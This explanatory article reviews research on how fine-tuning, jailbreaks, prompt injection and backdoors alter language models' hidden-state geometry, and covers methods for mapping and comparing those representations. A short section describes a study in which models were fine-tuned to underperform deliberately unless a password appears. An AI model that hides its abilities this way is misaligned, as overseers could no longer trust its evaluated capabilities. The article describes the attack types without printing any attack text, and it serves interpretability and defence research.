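# How fine-tuning and adversarial inputs shift the representational landscape of a language model

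## Hidden states, fine-tuning and adversarial inputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The model's representational landscape is the arrangement of these lists, meaning which ones are close together, what groups they form, and how this changes from one stage of the computation to the next.

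Two common interventions seem to disturb the arrangement. Developers fine-tune models by training them further on a narrower set of examples, and attackers write adversarial inputs, which are texts meant to make a model act against its instructions or training. Researchers disagree about whether either one reorganises the landscape or only changes where texts fall within it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use the word "shift" for changes that have little in common.

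### From a prompt to a cloud of points

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a second step, the feedforward network, transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector usually changes gradually from layer to layer. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model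 computes its prediction of the next token from the last token's hidden state.

Researchers mostly work with that last token because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so no earlier token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) passed abstracts of scientific papers through 11 open models and kept, at every layer, the hidden state of the last token before the model began to write. For a set of N prompts, this gives each layer a table with N rows and, in Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 columns. If each row is treated as a set of coordinates, the table becomes a cloud of N points in 4,096 dimensions. Every layer has a cloud of the same prompts, so one can follow a prompt from layer to layer and see how the points around it change. Linking points that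 lie close together turns a cloud into a network, the representational map.

Using the last token is only one convention, though. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, either averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens or concatenated the last few. When they informally tried the last token alone, they found similar patterns but a weaker signal. So if a last-token map shows no structure, the hidden states may still contain some.

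### The usual arrangement, layer by layer

The same experiment shows fairly clearly what the representational landscape looks like before any intervention. Acevedo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and about 2,000 short English sentences. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a "syntax twin", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" had the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin "We can barely see the stars".

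Their similarity score compares neighbours and ignores positions. For each original sentence, they found the nearest other original and checked where its paraphrase ranks among the neighbours of the first sentence's paraphrase. They then repeated this starting from the paraphrases. The score is 1 minus the sum of all the ranks divided by N². If the two arrangements are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2 and sum to about N², so the score is about 0. If the nearest neighbours coincide, every rank is 1 and the score is close to 1.

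With the tokens joined end to end, syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. To check that meaning was responsible, the researchers averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages and removed the component along that average from the sentence's vector. This sharply reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Using translations of an unrelated sentence reduced it less. The much smaller Qwen2-7B behaved similarly. In Gemma3-12b, the semantic phase came earlier and was followed by a dip. No sentence was longer than ten words, so it's unclear how far these results apply to prompts of ordinary length.

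Translations follow a similar course. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) measures the cosine similarity of last-token hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, for reasoning questions in five languages. In both of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models tested, the similarity between versions of the same question in two languages rose towards the middle layers, stayed high for a while and fell at the end. The similarity between different questions in one language did the opposite. *LASA* (2026) reports clustering by language in early layers, by meaning in intermediate layers and by language again in later ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) likewise finds that the gap between translated and unrelated sentence pairs is most prominent in the middle layers. A plausible reason for the late reversal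 is that the last layers have to produce the next token in a particular language.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used each layer's hidden states as input to 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

A finding by Saglam and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They took abstracts from six subjects, from physics to quantitative biology, and for each of the 15 pairs of subjects fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of hidden states. The sets are linearly separable if such a boundary puts every point on its correct side. Accuracy rose with depth and was highest towards the final layers, well past the middle layers where paraphrases and translations are most alike.

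The two results are compatible, because a flat boundary needs only one direction along which the subjects differ, however slightly, while cosine similarity and nearest neighbours combine all directions. Two groups can therefore grow more alike overall and still be cleanly separated. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found a similar pattern in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. In three models of 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the hidden states for two senses of a word were most distinct in the middle layers and partly reconverged in the late ones, yet the models' next-token predictions differed most at the very end. Patching hidden states from one context into another indicated that the small late differences determine the output. A late-layer map based on similarity may therefore miss distinctions that matter a good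 deal for behaviour.

When a set has fewer points than the space has dimensions, a flat boundary almost always exists whatever the texts are about, so Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. Computer science and electrical engineering most often failed to separate fully, and masking 10% of the keywords destroyed the boundary between them. Other pairs stayed separable until the masking reached 50% to 60%. In the Mistral and Gemma models, accuracy rose and fell from layer to layer. The researchers suspect that the design of the attention step causes this, but say that their evidence doesn't settle it.

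A classifier can also separate classes perfectly by picking up on a property other than the one it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear classifier distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a 41-layer model, but the format of the tasks entirely explained the separation. The same problem could affect classifiers trained to detect attacks, since adversarial prompts usually differ from ordinary ones in length and style as well as in purpose.

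In some models, the progression from words to sentences to ideas across layers is uneven. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of short phrases. In Llama-3.2-3b, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects were easiest to predict from layers 2–7, relations between two objects from layers 8–12, and four-part analogies from layers 10–15. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, which has 80 layers, prediction of relations and analogies peaked around layers 12–16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25–33. The term "middle layers" is useful shorthand for small models but may cover more than one stage in large ones.

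### When the weights change

Fine-tuning starts from this landscape, so a cluster in a fine-tuned model may have existed before fine-tuning. For example, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that a linear classifier could tell instructions for different tasks apart with over 98% accuracy, and that this separation appeared in both the base models and the versions with further training.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the model after LoRA uses W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. A small r means far fewer parameters to train. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while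 B and A with r = 16 together have about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3. The AI company Thinking Machines argues in *LoRA Without Regret* that training after the first, general stage uses comparatively little data, so it seems wasteful to update all of a very large network to store it.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing a model's weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. These vectors are roughly the main directions along which a matrix stretches its input. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the existing directions, while LoRA added prominent new ones that resembled none of the old. When the researchers scaled down these new directions, the model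 recovered much of its earlier fit to general text and lost little performance on the new task. These findings concern weights, and a large change in weights need not produce a large change in representations. Still, they suggest some caution in applying results from LoRA-trained models to fully fine-tuned ones, which matters because many experiments use LoRA to save computing resources.

Both methods change the function from text to hidden states that a model's weights define, and this matters more for the representational landscape than how the methods differ. With access to both the base and fine-tuned models, one can therefore run the same prompts through each and compare the corresponding hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) did this with 10,000 samples of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For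 each of the first five tokens, it subtracted the base model's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts. Because both models process the same text, any difference comes from the fine-tuning.

### When the input changes

Adversarial inputs do not change a model's weights. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a request that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Many jailbreaks place the request inside a story or a hypothetical. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document or web page that the user has asked the model to process. The model follows the instruction as if it were part of the user's task.

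In both cases the function from text to hidden states is unchanged, so an ordinary prompt still produces the same hidden states, while adversarial inputs produce different ones. "The landscape shifted under attack" then means that the hidden states of attacked prompts form a cloud with a different position or shape from that of clean prompts. This difference may be important, but it is not a change in the model, and how informative it is depends heavily on which clean prompts are used for comparison.

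Harmless additions also move a prompt's hidden states. Saglam and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the same questions with and without a sentence of about 15 tokens asking for step-by-step reasoning. The hidden states of the two sets of prompts became linearly separable, and more sharply so than those of abstracts on different subjects. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before a question, also changes the input without changing the weights. So it is not very surprising that attacked prompts can be separated from clean ones, and the interesting question is whether attacks do something that other additions of similar length don't.

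Comparing jailbreaks with plain, harmless questions also mixes two differences, because jailbreaks have both an unusual framing and a harmful aim. Saglam and colleagues used the WildJailbreak dataset, which includes both harmless and harmful prompts, with direct and adversarial framings of each. In the final layer of the chat models they tested, the four types of prompt formed distinct clusters, but harmful jailbreaks overlapped with harmless prompts that had adversarial framing. At least some of the difference between jailbreaks and plain questions therefore seems to come from the framing. They note that they used only one dataset for this analysis.

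A backdoor combines a change to the weights with a change to the input. Someone fine-tunes the model to show a certain behaviour only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied a variant in which the trigger is a password. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B with LoRA to underperform on a set of questions unless the prompt contained the password, then compared hidden states with and without it.

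That comparison holds the weights fixed, so it measures the effect of the password in a model that already has the backdoor. Isolating the effect of the training would require four clouds, from the base model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the password. The base model is needed because a password is extra text, which moves the points even in a model without a backdoor. Only the part of the shift that is absent from the base model is due to the backdoor.

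### Movement and regrouping

Whether the weights changed or the inputs did, the points may end up in new places without ending up in new company. Take four requests: how to open a bank account, how to break into someone else's bank account, how to prune a rose bush, and how to steal a neighbour's rose bush. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, the first depending on the subject and the second on whether the request is harmful:

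| Request | Before | After movement | After regrouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open an account | (0, 0) | (10, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Break into an account | (0, 1) | (10, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Prune a rose bush | (4, 0) | (14, 5) | (4, 0) |
| Steal a rose bush | (4, 1) | (14, 6) | (4, 6) |

At the start, each request's nearest neighbour is the other request on the same subject, at a distance of 1, and the nearest request on the other subject is 4 away. Adding (10, 5) to every point changes all the positions but none of the distances. This is movement, because the inputs have new positions but the same neighbours. Rotating all the points together or doubling every distance would also count as movement.

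In the last column, the two harmful requests have moved up by 5 and the harmless ones have not moved. Opening an account is now 4 away from pruning roses and 6 away from breaking into an account, so the nearest neighbours have switched and the requests are grouped by harm instead of subject. This is regrouping, which is what "reorganise" should mean. The distance each point moved would have been misleading, since every point moved more than 11 units in the movement case and none moved more than 5 in the regrouping. The regrouping came from one constant shift along one direction, applied to only half of the requests.

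Minder and colleagues studied models after narrow fine-tuning, for example on false facts about baking or on number sequences that instil a preference for cats. The average difference between a fine-tuned model's hidden states and the base model's carried clear traces of the training topic, even on unrelated text. When they added this difference to the hidden states of the model trained to prefer cats during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer turned to cats. The broader training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

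A bias that is the same for every text is movement in the sense above, and it would leave the map unchanged. But an average can't show that every text moved by the same amount. Some may have moved more than others or in different directions, and those differences would produce regrouping. A neighbour-based score like that of Acevedo and colleagues is better suited to finding them, since shifting, rotating or rescaling the whole cloud doesn't change the score.

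Adversarial inputs also make it harder to test whether a prompt has kept its neighbours, because the test requires the same prompt in both sets and an attacked prompt is a different text. If each attacked prompt has a clean counterpart, one can treat the two as versions of a single item and compare their neighbours across the two sets, as one can with a sentence and its paraphrase. Fay and colleagues instead drew random samples of clean and injected prompts and compared the overall shapes of the two point clouds. A difference in shape does not show which prompts, if any, changed neighbours.

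## How the representations in a layer are drawn as a network

Whether a prompt has kept its neighbours depends on what counts as a neighbour, and there is more than one reasonable answer. To draw a network from hidden states, researchers have to decide what the nodes are, when two nodes get a link and where to put at least one cut-off. Five constructions recur in work on language models:

| Construction | Node | Link between two nodes | What one must choose |
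| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour network | One input | The inputs lie close together | Distance measure, and k or a threshold |
| Density-peak map | A region where inputs crowd together | The regions meet at a point of high density | k and a confidence level |
| Mapper graph | A small cluster from one slice of the cloud | The clusters share inputs | Projection, slices, overlap, clustering method |
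| Feature network | A sparse autoencoder feature | The features are active on the same tokens | Similarity measure, threshold, amount of text |
| Neuron network | A neuron | The neurons' activity is correlated | Similarity measure, threshold, amount of text |

Neighbour networks, density-peak maps and Mapper graphs are representational maps, because their nodes are inputs or groups of inputs. The nodes in feature and neuron networks are parts of the model, so these networks can change even when every input keeps the same neighbours.

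### One node per input

The most direct map has one node for each input and links inputs whose hidden states at a layer are close together. It links either each input to its k nearest neighbours or every pair closer than a threshold. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) defines the neighbours of a word as the k other words whose hidden states are most similar to its own, and repeats the analysis for six values of k between 5 and 200.

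If each input is linked to its k nearest neighbours, even an isolated input gets k links, some to distant points. A can also be among B's nearest neighbours without B being among A's, so one has to decide whether a one-sided match is enough for a link. A fixed distance threshold leaves isolated inputs without links and gives inputs in crowded regions many. Doubling every distance, which counts as movement, leaves each input's k nearest neighbours the same but removes links from a network with a fixed threshold.

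The four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes show how much the network can change with k while the points stay in place. In the starting arrangement, k = 1 gives two separate pairs, one for each subject. With k = 2, each request is also linked to the request on the other subject that has the same aim, so the network becomes a square in which subject and harm count equally. With k = 3, every request is linked to every other.

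Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Small World of Word Embeddings*, chose a similarity threshold that left no token cut off from the rest of the network. They took the starting vectors of all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, before any layer has processed them, and added links from the most similar pair downwards until the networks for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model were connected. This took the top 0.2% of pairs, or about a million links. The method removes an arbitrary choice, but how loose the threshold is depends on the most isolated tokens. The weakest link in the smaller model's network had a cosine similarity of only 0.095.

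### Clusters as nodes

Density-peak maps make a network of thousands of inputs easier to read by treating each crowded region as one node. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) drew such maps for Llama and Mistral models in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Their inputs were 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects.

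The method starts by estimating the intrinsic dimension. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the cloud of hidden states spreads out in fewer independent directions and may look locally like a sheet or a volume of modest dimension. If a cloud has d dimensions and even density, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so finding twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. That factor is 1.41 on a sheet (d = 2) and 1.05 in 14 dimensions. For each point, Doimo and colleagues divided the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to the k-th, then found the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The estimate depends on k, so they looked for a range of k in which it stayed roughly constant, and chose k = 16.

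The density around a point is then k/(NV), where N is the number of points and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches to the point's k-th neighbour. A good estimate of d is essential because volume grows as the radius to the power d. Suppose one point's 16th neighbour is 1% farther away than another's. In 10 dimensions, the density around the first point is about 10% lower. Using 4,096 dimensions instead would make it lower by a factor of more than 10^17, and the map would be meaningless.

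Next, the algorithm finds the local density peaks and assigns every other point to one of them to form clusters. Two neighbouring clusters meet at a saddle, the densest point on their border. Some peaks are accidents of sampling, so a t-test compares the logarithm of each peak's density with that of the saddle. If the difference is too small for the chosen confidence level, Z, the algorithm merges the two clusters, and repeats this until every remaining peak passes the test. Doimo and colleagues used Z = 1.6, their software's default, and checked their results with Z = 4 and with Z = 0, which keeps every local peak.

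The links between clusters depend on their dissimilarity, which is the logarithm of the highest peak density in the map minus the logarithm of the density at the saddle between the two clusters. Clusters with a high-density saddle between them therefore count as similar. The algorithm merges the most similar pair and, for each remaining cluster, averages its log saddle densities with the two merged clusters. It repeats this until all the clusters form a single tree.

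Unlike the common k-means method, density-peak maps do not require the number or shape of the clusters to be fixed beforehand, but they do need a lot of data. According to Doimo and colleagues, density estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, although the limit varies with the data. Most of their layers were below 16, but the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 21 in the middle of the network, so the map may be least reliable where training has changed the cloud.

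Mapper also groups inputs, but it slices the cloud first. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, applied it to RoBERTa-Large, an older text model that they had fine-tuned to detect offensive tweets. The steps are:

1. Project every hidden state to one number, or a few, with a function known as the lens. It might be the position along the direction of greatest variation, or the length of the vector.
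2. Cut the range of the projection into overlapping slices.
3. Within each slice, go back to the full hidden states and cluster them. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Link two nodes if they share an input, which can happen because the slices overlap.

The lens only determines which inputs the algorithm clusters together. The clustering still uses all dimensions, so Mapper can keep branches and gaps that a flat picture of the cloud would lose. The output depends heavily on the settings. Rair and colleagues used 40 slices with 30% overlap. More than 50 slices broke the graph into fragments and single nodes, and fewer than 30 hid its finer structure. Large overlaps filled the graph with near-duplicate nodes, while small ones split it artificially. They clustered with HDBSCAN, which adapts to local density and discards outliers as noise, so some inputs never appear in the graph. They tried six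 lenses, including two random projections to check whether the others picked up more than noise.

They chose the number of slices and the overlap after inspecting the graphs, which seems fine for exploring one model. For a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one, it would be safer to fix the settings beforehand, since values that suit one map could fragment the other. The lens needs similar care. If it follows the direction of greatest variation in each model's own cloud, the slices may run in different directions in the two models, and the graphs could differ for that reason alone. (Barcodes avoid the choice of a single distance by recording what happens at every distance, but they do not by themselves tell which inputs are neighbours.)

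### Parts of the model as nodes

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many are active mainly on text with a recognisable theme. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features per layer. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, for a total of more than 6 billion pairs.

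They measured similarity in four ways. The first is the ordinary correlation between two features' activity. The second, Jaccard similarity, is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The other two are directional. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is. They counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum.

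The amount of text also matters because each feature is rarely active. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, the figure was still 86%. Links based on so few joint activations can easily be coincidences.

Features within the same layer can also be linked. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features that were active together on only a few prompts. They found groups for concepts such as countries and for relations such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced answers appropriate to a different country or relation. These interventions are better evidence than co-activation alone, because features can be active together without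 affecting the same output.

Neuron networks use the model's own neurons as nodes, so they don't need an autoencoder. A neuron in the feedforward step computes one number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Researchers usually record every neuron's activity over many tokens, compute the correlation between each pair, and link the pairs that are strongly correlated.

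Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, linked neurons based on their influence on the output instead of their correlated activity. For each of about ten million prompts, they multiplied each neuron's activity by the rate at which the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes with that activity. The absolute value of this product estimates the neuron's influence on the prediction. For each prompt, they kept the top five neurons in each layer, then counted how many prompts each pair of neurons shared. Neurons that appear on many prompts often coincide by chance, so the researchers converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. They linked two neurons if the pair shared at least five prompts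 and had a z-score of at least 8.

Some researchers use the individual numbers in a hidden state as the "neurons" that form the network's nodes. In graph probing, they use the resulting network to try to predict a model's performance. Links in such a network can change when the representations move without regrouping. In the starting arrangement of the four requests, the subject coordinate takes the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 and the harm coordinate 0, 1, 0 and 1, so their correlation is zero. If all four points rotate together by 45 degrees, no distance changes and every request keeps its neighbours, but the correlation between the two coordinates rises to 0.88, which would add a strong link to the network.

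### Finding communities

Given a network, one usually wants to know whether it divides into groups. Modularity scores a proposed division by comparing the links inside each group with the number that chance would put there:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

The sum runs over all groups. Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number inside the group, and D is the sum of its members' link counts. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected after cutting every link in half and joining the halves at random, which preserves each node's number of links. If the links have strengths, sums of strengths replace the counts.

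For the four requests with k = 1, m is 2 and each subject pair has L = 1 and D = 2, so Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. With k = 2, m is 4 and each pair has L = 1 and D = 4, so Q = 2 × (1/4 − 1/4) = 0. Dividing the requests by harm instead also gives Q = 0. Adding one neighbour per request has erased the community structure. The effect is extreme because the map is so small, but it's a good reason to report modularity over a range of k.

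There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so algorithms search for a good one. Louvain starts with every node in its own group. It moves each node into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most, and when no move helps, it treats each group as a single node and starts again. Louvain can produce groups that are poorly connected or even disconnected. The Leiden algorithm adds a step that splits such groups before merging, which guarantees that every group is connected. Both algorithms can give different results depending on the order in which they visit the nodes, so it makes sense to run them several times and see which groups recur.

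Modularity can also miss small groups, a problem called the resolution limit. Merging two groups that have a single link between them adds 1/m to Q through the first term and subtracts D₁D₂/2m² through the second, so it raises Q whenever D₁D₂ is less than 2m. In a map of 10,000 prompts with about 10 links each, 2m is about 100,000. Two groups of 31 prompts have a D of about 310 each, so the product is about 96,000. An algorithm that maximises modularity will therefore tend to merge them, even if only one link connects them. This matters especially for fine-tuning, because narrow training could create a small new group that the algorithm absorbs into a larger one.

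One remedy is the Constant Potts Model, which Shilov and colleagues used as the objective for the Leiden algorithm. It scores each group by its internal links and subtracts a fixed penalty, γ, for every pair of nodes in the group. Whether two groups should merge then depends only on the links between them and their sizes, not on the size of the rest of the network. But someone has to choose γ, and no single value suited every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues ran six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the groups.

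### Maps of models that nobody has modified

The communities that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2024 mostly made sense to a human reader. Many were simple chains with one feature per layer, such as one for words about panic and fear that ran from layer 0 to layer 5. Others branched. For example, one feature for the word "evidence" responded to court cases, economics and scientific data, and a feature two layers later was specific to evidence in court. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers, when a feature needed a correlation of at least 0.95 to count as continuing into the next layer.

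GPT-3.5 wrote the feature descriptions, and Balcells and colleagues found that some were wrong. They also switched off earlier features to see whether later ones responded. The size of the effect was only weakly related to the correlation between the features, so the map is best read as a record of which features occur together.

Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, took the comparison with brains further. They studied the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, using transcoders from *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's open set of tools for studying Gemma 3. A transcoder, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, receives a sub-layer's input and has to reproduce its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives. Deng and Jin extracted 16,384 features for each feedforward layer and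 linked those that were active together over a million tokens of educational web text.

Both networks had four properties known from the cerebral cortex, with values that Deng and Jin call quantitatively similar. They were small worlds, meaning that a node's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and only a few steps separate any two nodes. They also had communities, a few hubs with very many links, and a mismatch between structural and functional connections. As depth increased, the content of the communities moved from tokenisation through syntax and semantics to morphology (the forms of words). That order fits the late return to surface form that Acevedo and colleagues and others saw in the arrangement of inputs.

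The parallel with the cortex is harder to assess, because small-world structure, communities and hubs occur in many large networks, including social networks and the web. Sharing them is therefore weak evidence of a common organisation. A million tokens may also be too few for stable links, judging by the counts from GPT-2 Small, although those were for a different kind of feature. Finally, a network of transcoder features may be close to a network of neurons, to the extent that its features correspond to individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) matches features in the Gemma models to individual neurons with nearly the same output direction, and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

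The neuron groups of Shilov and colleagues have the advantage of having been tested on prompts that were not used to find them. One group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the next-token probabilities drastically. The median KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are the same, was 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when the researchers kept these six neurons, plus four that are also among the most important on many other prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 feedforward neurons in the same layers. Across all the groups, 10.3% of new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a small group could explain, compared with 3% for a random baseline, so most of what the model does remains outside these groups. Coverage was 5.7% at the best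 single value of γ, so nearly half of the 10.3% came from pooling results across values of γ.

In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) claims to show that deep layers form small worlds. The nodes are the tokens of a single passage of 150 to 300 tokens, which Sayeedi describes as long context but is short by current standards. Two tokens are linked if the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds a threshold. In each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Sayeedi used a separate embedding model to pick two words with very different meanings at least 20 tokens apart, then counted the links on the shortest path between them. At a threshold of 0.81, a path almost never connected the two words in layer 2. A path connected them in 7.5% of passages in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 4.93 links on average, and in 42% of passages in layer 30 of Phi-3-Mini, with 3.6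 links on average.

These numbers are weak evidence. Another table in the same paper gives 92.4% and 3.42 steps for what appears to be the same layer of Qwen at the same threshold. The averages also leave out passages with no path, which are more than nine in ten even by the lower figure. Sayeedi also did not measure whether a token's neighbours are neighbours of each other, which is one of the two defining properties of a small-world network. The other property, short paths, is unremarkable on its own because random networks have it too. The average path in a random network is roughly the logarithm of the number of nodes divided by the logarithm of the average number of links per node, or about five steps for 300 nodes with three links each.

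### Hubs, outlier dimensions and the missing baseline

The difference between layers in Sayeedi's networks may come from the similarity measure. In many models, a few of the numbers in a hidden state are far larger than the rest. Suppose one of 4,096 numbers is 100 for every input and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated inputs would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, nearly all of it from that one number. If such a shared component grows with depth, more pairs will cross a fixed threshold, and the network will seem to become connected suddenly even if the relationships between tokens haven't changed.

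Subtracting the average vector from every hidden state, as Liu and colleagues did with their word embeddings, removes a component that is the same for all inputs. But a large number that varies from input to input will still dominate the differences between hidden states. Dividing each number by its standard deviation fixes this, but gives minor dimensions as much weight as important ones. Ideally, the map should look similar either way. Both models in a comparison need the same treatment.

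A related problem is hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In spaces with many dimensions, points near the centre of the cloud tend to become hubs. A hub can connect groups that have little to do with each other and shorten paths across the whole network. If a hub moves, it drops out of many neighbour lists, which looks like widespread regrouping. In the network from the smaller Llama 2 model, Liu and colleagues found an average of 64 links per token with a standard deviation of 68, so the links were very unevenly spread. When the points are inputs, keeping a link only if each point is among the other's nearest neighbours weakens the hubs. Shilov and colleagues used z-scores for the same purpose and also removed 17 neurons that were among the most important on over 20% of prompts.

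A map based on cosine similarity also leaves out the lengths of the vectors, which can carry information. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) reports that in models from BERT to Llama 3.2 3B, the directions of some tokens' vectors predict the lengths of the other tokens' vectors in the same text, often strongly. Early in the network, these tokens are mostly function words such as "the", and vectors that point the same way as theirs tend to be short.

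A network's modularity needs a baseline for comparison, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find one with positive modularity in almost any sparse network, including a random one. The standard baseline is a copy of the network rewired by picking two links at random, say A–B and C–D, replacing them with A–D and C–B, and repeating this many times. Every node keeps its number of links, but any grouping disappears. If the real network's modularity is no higher than that of many rewired copies, its communities probably mean nothing. The random networks in the word-embedding study matched the real ones only in their total number of links. Their clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, was 0.002 to 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.33 in the real networks. Part of that gap could come from hubs, which rewired copies would keep but these random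 networks lack.

For maps of inputs, rewiring is still too easy a test. If input A is close to both B and C, then B and C can't be very far apart, so a neighbour network contains many triangles even if the points are scattered at random. Rewiring destroys these triangles, so almost any set of points looks structured by comparison. A stricter baseline shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs and then draws a new map by the same rules. This keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the patterns across coordinates.

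Comparing a network with a baseline that doesn't use one can also be useful. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) drew each of 2,048 features of GPT-2 Small as a small graph of the tokens that occur near its strong activations, then clustered the features by the similarity of their graphs. It scored the clusters by the share of features that had their cluster's majority type, such as alphabetic or symbolic. The graphs scored 0.760, lower than the 0.854 for simple token counts, but they isolated some clusters of alphabetic features that a comparison of the features' directions missed.

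## How two representational maps are compared

A base model and its fine-tuned version can both produce maps with clear communities, but those communities may contain different prompts. To check, researchers run the same N prompts through both models and record the hidden states in two tables, X from before the intervention and Y from after it. Row i of each table corresponds to prompt i. With adversarial inputs, each attacked prompt needs a clean counterpart.

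### Matching vectors

The simplest score compares each hidden state with its counterpart:

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

Here xᵢ·yᵢ is the dot product of the two vectors and ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of xᵢ. Researchers usually report the average score over all prompts. The score is meaningful only if each coordinate means the same thing in both tables. That assumption is reasonable for a fine-tuned model, which starts with the base model's coordinates, but not for two models trained separately.

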